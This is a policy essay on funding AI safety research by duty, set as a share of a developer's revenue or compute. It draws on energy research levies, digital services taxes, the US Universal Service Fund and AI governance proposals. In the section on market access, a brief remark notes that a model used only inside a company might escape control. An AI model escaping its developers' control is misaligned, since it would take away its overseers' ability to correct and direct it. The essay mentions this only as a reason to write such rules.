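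Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Data on AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A government could therefore require a few cloud companies to report how much compute each developer rents, including from data centers abroad. A developer could not then hide a training run by moving it to an American company's data center in another country. Belfield describes American reporting rules of this kind as a first step towards regular audits.

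The concentration may not last if a duty makes new data centers less attractive. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips will provide only 30% of capacity in a year and 9% in two years. Companies could therefore shift most of their computing abroad by building new data centers there, without moving any existing chips. They would need sites with enough electricity, though, and a research duty of 1% of revenue is unlikely to justify waiting for one. A much larger charge that applied only to compute inside the country might justify the wait.

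### Charging sales where the customers are

A government can avoid much of this problem by basing the duty on sales to its own residents. The duty is then the same wherever the developer, its staff and its chips are located. Several governments have taxed internet companies this way because the companies earned a lot from local users but reported little taxable profit in the country.

| Measure | Rate and base | What happened |
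|---|---|---|
| Britain's digital services tax | 2% of revenue that large search engines, social networks and marketplaces earn from British users | In force since 2020 |
| France's digital services tax | 3% of large companies' revenue from French advertising and online marketplaces | In force since 2019; the US approved tariffs in response, then suspended them |
| Canada's digital services tax | 3% of large companies' revenue from Canadian users | Canada dropped it in June 2025, the day before the first payments |
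| Canada's streaming contributions | 5% of foreign and other independent services' Canadian revenue | Apple, Amazon and Spotify challenged it in court |
| Maryland's digital advertising tax | 2.5% to 10% of revenue from advertising in the state | Years of litigation |

These taxes show that a government can measure a foreign company's local digital sales well enough to tax them. Britain's tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 90% of it from five corporate groups. Few companies would pay a duty on AI developers, too.

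Some companies also passed these taxes on to their customers. Google added a 2% fee to bills for advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised the fees it charged British sellers by 2%. Both companies had strong market positions, so an AI developer with closer rivals might recover less from its customers. Maryland tried to stop companies from listing its tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that this restriction violated the First Amendment.

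Britain's tax exempts companies that make a loss on the taxed services. This is reasonable for a tax meant to stand in for a tax on profits, but the same exemption would weaken a safety mandate, since an AI developer may be making a loss because it is spending so heavily on more capable models.

If every country based its duty on local sales, the duties would also never count the same revenue twice. At a rate of 1%, a developer with worldwide revenue of $70 billion would owe $700 million in all. If 20 countries each demanded 1% of its worldwide revenue, it would owe $14 billion. Those countries could avoid the duplication by letting the same research count towards every duty.

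A charge on sales could also cover open-weight models if the government required the American companies that host them to pay into a research fund. That would reduce the models' price advantage. A business that ran a model on its own chips would still avoid the charge, because no sale would take place.

### Canada's streaming contributions

Canada's rules for streaming services are closer to a research mandate than the digital taxes are, because the money has a specific purpose. In June 2024 the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, required streaming services with at least C$25 million of yearly Canadian revenue to contribute 5% of it to Canadian programmes, music and local news. Services owned by Canadian broadcasters were exempt because those broadcasters already had similar duties. The regulator expected to raise about C$200 million a year, mostly for independent funds. Video services could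 meet part of the requirement by spending directly on Canadian programmes.

Apple, Amazon and Spotify appealed, and in December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal suspended their payments while it considered the case. The companies objected to subsidising a system they had not asked to join. An AI developer could make the same objection to paying for a rival's research, though not to paying for research it ran itself.

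### American retaliation

Most of the companies that pay these charges are American, and the US government has treated the charges as trade barriers. In 2020 it responded to France's tax by approving 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, such as cosmetics and handbags. In 2021 it prepared tariffs against six other countries. It suspended all of these tariffs while governments negotiated over international tax rules.

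The pressure increased in 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June because of its digital tax, and Canada abandoned the tax two days later. In August he threatened to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept such taxes. In October Malaysia promised the United States not to impose a digital services tax or make American cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. In December the US Trade Representative named the French AI developer Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in a dispute over EU technology rules.

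A foreign research duty on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would invite the same response, even if the treasury received none of the money. Malaysia's promise covered payments into a fund as well as taxes. The threat to withhold chips would be especially serious for a country that wanted its own AI industry. Retaliation doesn't always succeed, since Britain and France kept their taxes, but Canada's retreat shows how exposed a country is when most of its exports go to the United States.

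The American government would find it harder to object if it imposed the same duty at home. It could also charge foreign developers on their American sales without fearing the loss of its own companies' largest market. The United States therefore has a much better chance than any other country of making a sales-based duty last.

### Making market access conditional

The EU's AI Act uses access to customers in another way, by regulating companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher,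 and to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The Act does not require a minimum amount of safety research. If the EU added such a requirement, it could apply it to a developer's research worldwide, not just to its European revenue. The maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion would be about $2 billion, three times what the developer would spend if it had to put 1% of all its sales into safety research.

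The developer could still leave the market. Suppose a fraction *e* of its revenue comes from the EU, and it keeps a fraction *m* of that revenue after the cost of serving those customers. A duty of *d* on worldwide revenue is worth accepting if

*d* ≤ *m* × *e*.

If the EU provides 15% of a developer's revenue and the developer keeps 40% of that, a duty can take up to 6% of the developer's total revenue before it would do better to leave. The developer would accept a 1% duty and stay. Having to spend a third of its research budget on safety could cost it about 13% of revenue, going by Anthropic's figures for early 2026, so it would leave. To impose a duty that large, a government would need a market that supplied about a third of the developer's revenue. Probably only the United States, or several large markets acting together, could do so. A country that provided 1% of revenue could demand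 no more than 0.4%.

Companies do sometimes withdraw. When Canada required large platforms to pay news publishers, Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. News was worth less to Meta than the payments. Meta also withheld some of its open-weight models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. Leaving a whole market is a much bigger sacrifice, though, and a developer that left Europe would lose its customers there to competitors.

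Conditions on market access work less well for models that never reach the market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. A developer could use its most capable model only inside the company, where it might speed up research but might also escape control. A company-wide obligation would have to cover this internal use too, or developers would have another reason to keep their strongest models private.

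Belfield proposes closing the remaining gaps through agreements between governments. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. If the standard included a duty to fund safety research, a developer would gain little by moving to a country without that duty, because it could not buy enough chips there. The plan would need the United States and its allies to put safety conditions ahead of chip sales. The American decision to license the sale of more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue did the opposite.

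### Would a duty help foreign rivals?

The usual objection to a national mandate is that it slows the companies that obey it and lets foreign developers catch up. If a Chinese developer with less interest in safety took the lead, the mandate might make the world less safe.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to deliberately run AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell AI services. He takes the safety case for this policy as given and asks whether it would weaken the country against China. His answer rests on compute, because he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China but a research lead of only a few months.

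Parrack calculates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. The table uses this relation to estimate how much two very different safety requirements would slow a developer's capability research. It assumes that the developer did no safety research before and that all the compute comes out of capability research. The 1% duty takes 2.5% of research compute, which is roughly the figure for Anthropic in early 2026.

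| Requirement | Compute left for capability research | Time needed for a year's progress | Speed compared with Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months | 1.87 times |
| 1% of revenue | 97.5% | 12.2 months | 1.85 times |
| A third of research compute | 66.7% | 14.7 months | 1.53 times |

The 1% duty would delay a year's progress by less than five days. That seems unlikely to decide a contest between countries, since a single failed training run can cause a longer delay. Parrack notes that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. If safety research prevented one such setback, the company might finish sooner than it would have without the duty.

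Moving a third of research compute, however, would delay the American developer by nearly three months a year, about as long as the lead Parrack describes. In his model the developer would still be faster than its rival and could keep extending its lead, but that conclusion depends on the 3.5-fold advantage being real and on compute mattering as much as he thinks.

If American developers really did research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown well beyond a few months. Chinese developers may be keeping up by learning from published work, training on the outputs of American models or using better methods. Parrack himself warns that China could erase most of the lead overnight by stealing a model. More compute does not protect a developer from theft, but a slower pace would give it time to improve its security.

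The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% imply a ratio of about seven to one, not nine. The shares are based on where chips are located, so they don't account for computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Smuggling adds uncertainty, since Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. National totals are also a poor guide to what individual developers have, and China could combine its chips in one project more easily than several American competitors could.

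Export controls affect the AI race with China more than a small research spending requirement would. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. If the controls hold, American developers could probably meet a substantial safety requirement without losing their lead. If the controls fail, or Washington allows far more chip sales to China, committing a third of research compute to safety could put American developers at a serious disadvantage, while spending 1% of revenue would still make almost no difference to the race.

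Other countries cannot rely on the same reply. Britain and France have no large lead in compute to give up, and a heavy duty on research inside their borders could lead developers to build their next laboratory elsewhere. A low duty on local sales carries less risk, because foreign companies owe it on the same terms as domestic ones.

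## Why was revenue the base in energy, and what would it measure at an AI developer?

A spending mandate set as a percentage of sales needs a reliable sales figure. Energy regulators had one, because they already collected it for other purposes and companies had few ways to understate it.

### Why officials preferred revenue to profit

Suppose a grid company has revenue of 1 billion reais and costs of 900 million, so its profit is 100 million. If it starts paying its parent company another 40 million a year for "management services", its profit falls by 40% and its revenue stays the same. Paying more interest on a loan from the parent has a similar effect. Officials would have to check every such cost if they charged a percentage of profit, but only sales if they charged a percentage of revenue.

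Brazil's oil rules use both net and gross revenue as bases. The special participation levy applies to a field's net revenue, which is gross revenue minus royalties, exploration spending, operating costs, depreciation and taxes. The oil regulator, ANP, therefore has to decide which costs count. The research duty allows no deductions from gross revenue, so the amount does not depend on what a field costs to run, although costs help determine whether a field under a concession owes it.

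Research spending would have been a worse base than profit. A utility that did no research would have owed nothing, and one that did some could have reduced its bill by doing less. In 1994 American utilities spent about 0.3% of revenue on research, so a percentage of that would have raised little money.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford. Two companies with the same sales owe the same amount even if one is losing money.

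### Meters, prices and standard accounts

Brazil defines revenue differently for oil and electricity. In oil, the base is gross revenue, which is the volume produced multiplied by a reference price. In electricity, the base is net operating revenue, which is what the company bills minus sales taxes and certain charges it collects for national programmes. If a distributor bills 1.4 billion reais, of which 400 million is taxes and charges, its base is 1 billion and it owes 5 million for research at the current 0.5%. On the gross figure it would owe 7 million, and the amount would rise whenever a state raised its sales tax.

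Revenue is price times quantity, and energy regulators could check both. Meters recorded the quantity. ANEEL, the electricity regulator, set distributors' tariffs. ANP, the oil regulator, set the reference price for oil, so a producer owes the duty even on crude it sends to its own refinery.

Regulators also standardized companies' accounts. ANEEL does this for the electricity industry, and FERC, the American energy regulator, does it for utilities and pipelines, so every company records the same kind of sale under the same heading. FERC's system gives large electric utilities a separate account for research, number 188, where they must list each project's purpose and cost. Officials can use such a record to compare what a company was required to spend on research with what it spent. But the record covers only the regulated company, so research seemed to disappear when utilities moved their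 laboratories into other businesses.

### How the telephone base shrank

Even when companies keep good accounts, customers can move to services outside the revenue base. The clearest example is the American Universal Service Fund, which spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on cheaper telephone and internet service for poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. It does not fund research, but it is funded by a percentage of revenue.

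Telephone companies pay a share of what they earn from interstate and international calls and similar services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the rate every quarter:

*rate* = *expected programme costs* / *expected assessable revenue*.

If revenue falls and costs do not, the rate has to rise. The rate was 6.9% in 2001, according to the Benton Institute's *USForward*. The table shows later figures from the FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025).

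| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue inside the base | $57.5 billion | $41.4 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Reporting companies' revenue from other services | $311.4 billion | $379.5 billion | $469.3 billion |
| Rate in the fourth quarter | 17.4% | 27.1% | 35.8% |

The companies' total revenue was higher in 2024 than in 2016, but the growth was in internet access and other services that the charge did not cover. Mobile companies' telephone revenue fell from $75.3 billion in 2015 to $27.5 billion in 2024 because Americans were paying for data instead of calls.

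The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) notes that the fund's yearly payments stayed fairly stable from 2016 to 2025, and concludes that the rate rose mainly because the base shrank. The latest increases probably have other causes too. In November, USAC (2026), which administers the fund, announced a proposed rate of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027. Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, reports that this is the third record in a row. The proposed rate is 15% higher than the previous quarter's 42.0%, while the base shrank by only about 3% in all of 2024. Costs and unspent funds also affect the rate. The FCC (2026) used $125 million of unspent funds to lower the rate for the third quarter of 2026.

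At these rates, it matters whether companies owe the charge on the money they collect to pay it. They add the charge to customers' bills, and that money counts as revenue. USAC's *Contribution Factors* describes a correction that takes this money out of the base. With the correction, a company that sells $100 of assessable service adds about $48 to the bill. Without it, the company would have to add $93, because the charge would take 48.3% of the full $193. Brazil's electricity duty does apply to the money collected to pay it, but at a rate of 1% this makes almost no difference.

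Companies can also shrink the base through accounting. Many sell telephone and internet service together for one price and decide how to divide that price between them. The *USForward Report* (2021), from the telecommunications trade association INCOMPAS, found that companies were assigning only a small part to telephone service. If a company sells a bundle for $80 and assigns $20 to assessable calls, it owes $9.66 at the new rate. If it assigns $10, it owes $4.83, and the customer gets the same service for the same price before the charge. Each increase in the rate strengthens the incentive to assign less.

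Officials have known about the problem since at least 2005, when the Congressional Budget Office's *Financing Universal Telephone Service* considered replacing the revenue charge with a fee for each telephone number or for the capacity of each line. INCOMPAS calculated in 2021 that including broadband revenue would bring the rate below 4%. But an FCC chair warned in 2024 that this would raise the price of internet access, and online companies argue that the FCC has no authority to charge them. Bills now in Congress would cover both broadband providers and online companies. Every company outside the base has a reason to oppose being added, so it is much easier to define a base broadly at the start than to widen it later.

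The Supreme Court upheld the fund's basic structure in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the rate for the last quarter of 2025. Clement (2026) wrote in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that Congress had never authorised the FCC to create USAC, so the FCC could not rely on it to set the rate. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. A government that wants an outside body to calculate an AI research charge should authorise that body in the statute.

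A shrinking base would be harder to notice under a research mandate. The telephone fund has to raise a certain sum, so its rate rises as the base shrinks, and people complain. A mandate normally fixes the rate and lets the sum fall. One per cent of the telephone base would have raised $603 million in 2015 and $329 million in 2024, and nobody's bill would have gone up. A 1% duty would also give companies less reason to relabel their sales, since each dollar moved out of the base would save them one cent instead of 48. But a low rate would not have kept customers from switching to data.

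### Which sales are AI sales?

The telephone charge requires separating calls from everything else a company sells. A duty on AI revenue would require separating AI sales from other sales, which is easiest when a developer sells little else. When a business buys a million tokens from Anthropic, the invoice shows the price and quantity, and an auditor can check both.

AI revenue is harder to separate in office software. Until January 2025, Google sold a business version of its Workspace software for $12 per user a month and its Gemini AI assistant as a $20 addition. It then included Gemini in the standard plan and raised the price to $14. The AI revenue might be the $2 increase. But accounting rules generally require companies to divide a bundle's price in proportion to the separate prices of its parts, which would assign 20/32 of the $14, or $8.75, to Gemini. For 10 million users, a 1% duty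 would come to $2.4 million a year by the first method and $10.5 million by the second. Once a company stops selling the AI separately, officials also have no current price to look up, and the company has to estimate one.

Search is harder still, because users pay nothing for the AI-written answers above the results. Google earns its money from advertisers. Some of that revenue would disappear without the AI answers, but nobody can observe how much. A government could avoid the question by counting all of Google's revenue. It would then be charging mostly for search advertising, and Google would owe far more than Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the size of their AI research programmes.

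### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy models through a cloud company such as Amazon, which bills the customer and keeps part of the money. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25. Under accounting rules, a developer that controls the service until the customer receives it reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $25. If the cloud company controls the service and resells it, the developer reports only $75. Two developers with identical sales could therefore owe different amounts, and a developer might reduce what it owes by changing its contracts.

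If the cloud company also owed the duty, officials might count the same purchase twice, as $75 at the developer and $100 at the cloud company. The FCC solved this problem for telephones by charging only the company that sells to the final customer. In 2024, companies did not have to contribute on the industry's wholesale telecommunications revenue, which was about $35 billion. When a company sells to a reseller that is exempt from the charge, the FCC treats the reseller as the final customer, so the money still counts once.

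That rule would suit an AI levy that paid into a common fund. It would work less well if each developer had to do its own research, because the duty would fall on a cloud company that hadn't trained the model. A simpler rule for AI would base the developer's obligation on what it finally receives, $75 in this example, however it records the sale.

### Use without a sale

A developer's own staff may be among the heaviest users of its models, but they do not pay. At least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, according to Gan, which suggests that a revenue base could miss much of a developer's activity. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal research would owe nothing on that model, even if it were the company's most dangerous one.

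Officials could borrow ANP's solution and multiply a metered quantity by a reference price. If a developer's staff generated 10 trillion tokens in a month with a model that sells for $20 per million, the imputed revenue would be $200 million and a 1% duty would add $2 million. This works only for models with a list price, and unreleased models don't have one. If officials chose a price themselves, the duty would in effect be a charge on the amount of computing, and the company could dispute the price they chose.

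Models that developers give away cause a similar problem. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, the hosting companies that run it for customers collect the revenue. The developer may benefit in other ways, such as attracting researchers or weakening a competitor, but these benefits don't count as revenue. The free version of a chatbot also brings in no revenue unless it carries advertisements.

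Some developers have large research budgets but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, so a mandate set at one per cent of revenue would have required it to spend nothing.

Even when all of a developer's revenue is visible, it may not grow at the same pace as the research that makes its models more capable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost fivefold. A duty of 1% of revenue would also have risen twelvefold, making it about two and a half times as large relative to that spending. If a developer's sales stalled while it kept buying chips, the duty would shrink relative to the research.

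### Laws that combine several measures

American lawmakers have mostly used revenue to decide which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, at first used only a compute test. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. A later analysis by the committee records an increase to $500 million, one of several changes meant to answer opponents. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

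SB 53 counts all revenue, so nobody has to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI. Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general was to prefer definitions that outsiders could verify and that a developer could apply before training a model. The previous year's revenue fits both criteria well, at least for companies that publish their accounts.

In its framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with either more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue" or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a developer with no product. A company would also gain less by arguing that its AI revenue was really search or software revenue, since a large research budget would bring it under the rules anyway.

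Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a "large" developer as one with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, each counted over three years. The bill counts spending whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so a developer cannot reduce the total by choosing one method over the other. A developer that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not qualify as large, because it must meet both thresholds.

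| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Financial test | Covers a large developer with no revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million of gross revenue in a year | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research in a year | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Yes | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | No |
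| California ballot proposal | Optional | Any two of six tests, including revenue, research spending, valuation and compute | Yes |

### The California ballot proposal

Of the four, only the ballot proposal would have charged developers a percentage of revenue. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed a state commission to regulate frontier developers with substantial research operations in California. Each company would have paid up to 0.5% of its revenue from Californian customers every year, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million. The commission would have worked out that revenue from evidence such as users' locations and billing addresses. A company with no revenue would have paid based on its research spending in California.

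The money could only fund running the commission and enforcing the act, so it would have paid for a regulator, not safety research. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) put the state's likely costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies' fees and penalties would generally have covered.

The $20 million maximum would have made precise revenue figures unnecessary for the largest companies. At the full 0.5% rate, a developer would have reached the maximum with $4 billion of Californian revenue, and a company with $10 billion would have paid an effective rate of 0.2%. A maximum makes sense for a regulator with a limited budget, but a research mandate with the same maximum would stop growing once developers became very large.

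The switch between bases also had a weakness. The research base applied only to "pre-revenue companies". Read literally, this meant that a developer with $1 billion of research in California could sell a few subscriptions, move to the revenue base and owe the $50,000 minimum. The commission might have written rules against this. A safer formula would charge whichever amount is larger:

*duty* = the greater of (*a* × *revenue*) and (*b* × *research spending*).

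If *a* is 1% and *b* is 2%, a developer with revenue of $20 billion and research spending of $10 billion owes $200 million on either measure. A developer that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing owes $60 million.

The formula is open to the same objection as a charge on research, which is that a company can owe less by doing less research. That would have defeated the purpose in energy, where governments wanted more research of almost every kind. People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome that incentive, as long as developers cut capability research rather than just renaming it product engineering.

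Californians never voted on the proposal. Alexander Oldham, who wrote it, got permission on 4 February 2026 to collect the 546,651 signatures he needed, but withdrew the proposal within weeks. Hackeling (2026) notified county officials of the withdrawal on 26 February in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Oldham said that OpenAI had pressured him after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. He said he had written the measure himself, with legal help from chatbots. We can learn little from the withdrawal about whether the charge would have worked, because no company had to calculate or pay it.

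### Threshold, base or neither

Revenue is most useful as a threshold, because a threshold can work even when the revenue figure is badly wrong. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The company could leave 99% of that out of its accounts and still exceed SB 53's $500 million threshold. If its required research spending were a percentage of revenue, the same omission would cut what it owed by 99%. A threshold should also cover developers whose spending exceeds a set amount, so that it includes those with no sales.

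Revenue suits companies that mainly sell access to their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A government would need to define in advance what counts as revenue, including for bundled products and sales through cloud companies, and require every developer to report it in the same way. It could prescribe standard accounts, as FERC did, with a separate one for safety research. For Google and Meta, officials would have to use either an estimate of AI revenue, which the company could dispute, or total revenue, which comes mostly from advertising. The half of the combined formula based on research spending would limit how much these companies could save from a low estimate.

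Revenue works neither as a threshold nor as a base for a model that a developer uses only internally. A company could train such a model with investors' money and use it to build the next one before selling anything. Officials would have to look for chips, electricity and staff instead.

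## Can a research duty be set as a share of compute?

A duty set as a share of compute would cover cases that a revenue duty misses, such as models that a developer uses only internally and start-ups with nothing to sell. It would also apply directly to the chips that safety and capability researchers compete for.

A research duty set as a share of revenue might not change how a developer uses its chips, because the developer could spend the required money on salaries and university grants. Some of that research might be excellent, but it would not relieve any shortage of chips on the safety team.

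Money doesn't always end such a shortage quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. A developer can still outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI's analysis of who uses AI compute estimated that OpenAI accounted for only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But as frontier developers take a larger share, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes, and they will increasingly bid against one another.

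Compute is also starting to replace researchers' labour. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. A model doing research uses compute for inference, so a share of compute covers its labour as well as the experiments it runs.

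Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and often belong to a cloud company that bills by the hour. An auditor can compare the developer's own total with purchase, electricity and billing records, but it is much harder to find out what the chips were used for.

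### Operations, chip-hours and cost

Lawmakers could measure compute in operations (the additions and multiplications that chips perform), in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), or by what the developer pays for it.

Operations, chip-hours and dollars are only loosely related. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Newer chips would take fewer hours, and a developer with a better contract would pay less for the same work.

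| Measure | Old chips | Idle capacity | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Count for the work they do | Does not count | Counts like owned capacity |
| Chip-hours | Count as much as new chips, unless the rule adjusts for speed | Counts only if the rule covers all installed chips | Counts like owned capacity |
| Cost | Count for little once the company has written them off | Counts, because the company still pays for it | Counts at the rental price, including the cloud company's profit |

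Suppose a developer has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones, and each new chip is three times as fast as an old one. If the law requires 20% of chip-hours to go to safety, the developer can comply by giving its safety team all the old chips. The team would then have only 7.7% of the developer's computing power.

Measuring the share by cost creates a similar problem with rented chips. If a developer pays twice as much per hour for short-term rentals as for its other chips, it can assign the rentals to safety and meet a 20% share of cost with 11% of its computing. Measuring by cost also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because Google runs its models on its own chips, while a developer that rents the same amount of computing also pays for the cloud company's profit.

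Counting operations avoids both problems but undercounts inference. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in training. A safety team that mostly tests existing models would seem to use less compute than it does.

Chip-hours adjusted for speed are probably the best compromise. The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow AI development, has published a proposal that would convert every type of chip into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100 (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Developers would publish the conversion ratios, which matter because a chip that is three times as fast as another at training may be only twice as fast at inference. The proposal would also have idle capacity reported separately, including spare chips, chips that are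 out of service and new ones that have not started work. A safety requirement should count only hours of use, or a developer could reserve chips for safety and leave them switched off.

Rented chips should count toward the compute of the company that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this approach in estimating developers' compute, because some developers rent most of their capacity. A law would also have to settle how to count the chips a cloud company uses to run Anthropic's model for its own customers, since Anthropic neither owns nor rents them.

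### Why training runs are too narrow a base

Existing AI laws generally cover models or developers based on the number of operations used to train a single model, but that number misses a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute, so the public could not have worked this out.

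Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Finding those algorithms takes compute too, because researchers have to test many ideas that never become part of a finished model. At the speed in the earlier example, a developer with 500,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about six days. A duty based on the developer's largest training run could leave out most of the compute it uses in a year.

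Evidence from inside Anthropic supports a broader base than compute for the duty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's research for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

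Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He models progress as proportional to

*labour*^0.55 × *research compute*^0.45,

where research compute includes experiments, and labour may come from people or AI. Researchers who work faster need more chips to test their ideas, so a company whose staff speed up has good reason to buy more. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But neither account suggests that the size of training runs is a good measure of research.

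Another weakness of rules that only delay training runs is that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, as Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The next permitted run could then produce a sudden jump in capability, and foreign developers could steal the unused methods before that run.

Some developers would rather limit models' capabilities than the resources used to train them. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit might slow development, but a company could obey it without doing any particular amount of safety research.

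### The proposals and what they measure

| Proposal | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% for safety, over four years | Compute it had secured by the date of the pledge |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third for safety and ethical use | AI research budgets |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Compute |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | At most 15% for capability research | Compute |

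OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded because it was for 20% of the company's compute as of July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. The wording also left unclear how much the safety team should get each year.

The team did not last into the later years of the commitment. OpenAI broke it up in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had published no figures that outsiders could use to check the allocation.

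Bengio and colleagues call for a research duty based on spending, which includes salaries as well as chips. A developer could meet it by hiring hundreds of safety researchers and giving them very little compute to share.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal is much stricter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as one option for slowing development, requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety, with auditors checking both. If both are shares of all compute, at most 5% is left for capability research and other uses. If the 25% applied only to compute not used for customers, and customers got 70%, safety would get 7.5% of the total and capability research and other uses would get 22.5%. If a statute didn't specify the base, companies would argue over a more than fourfold difference in how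 much compute they could use for capability research.

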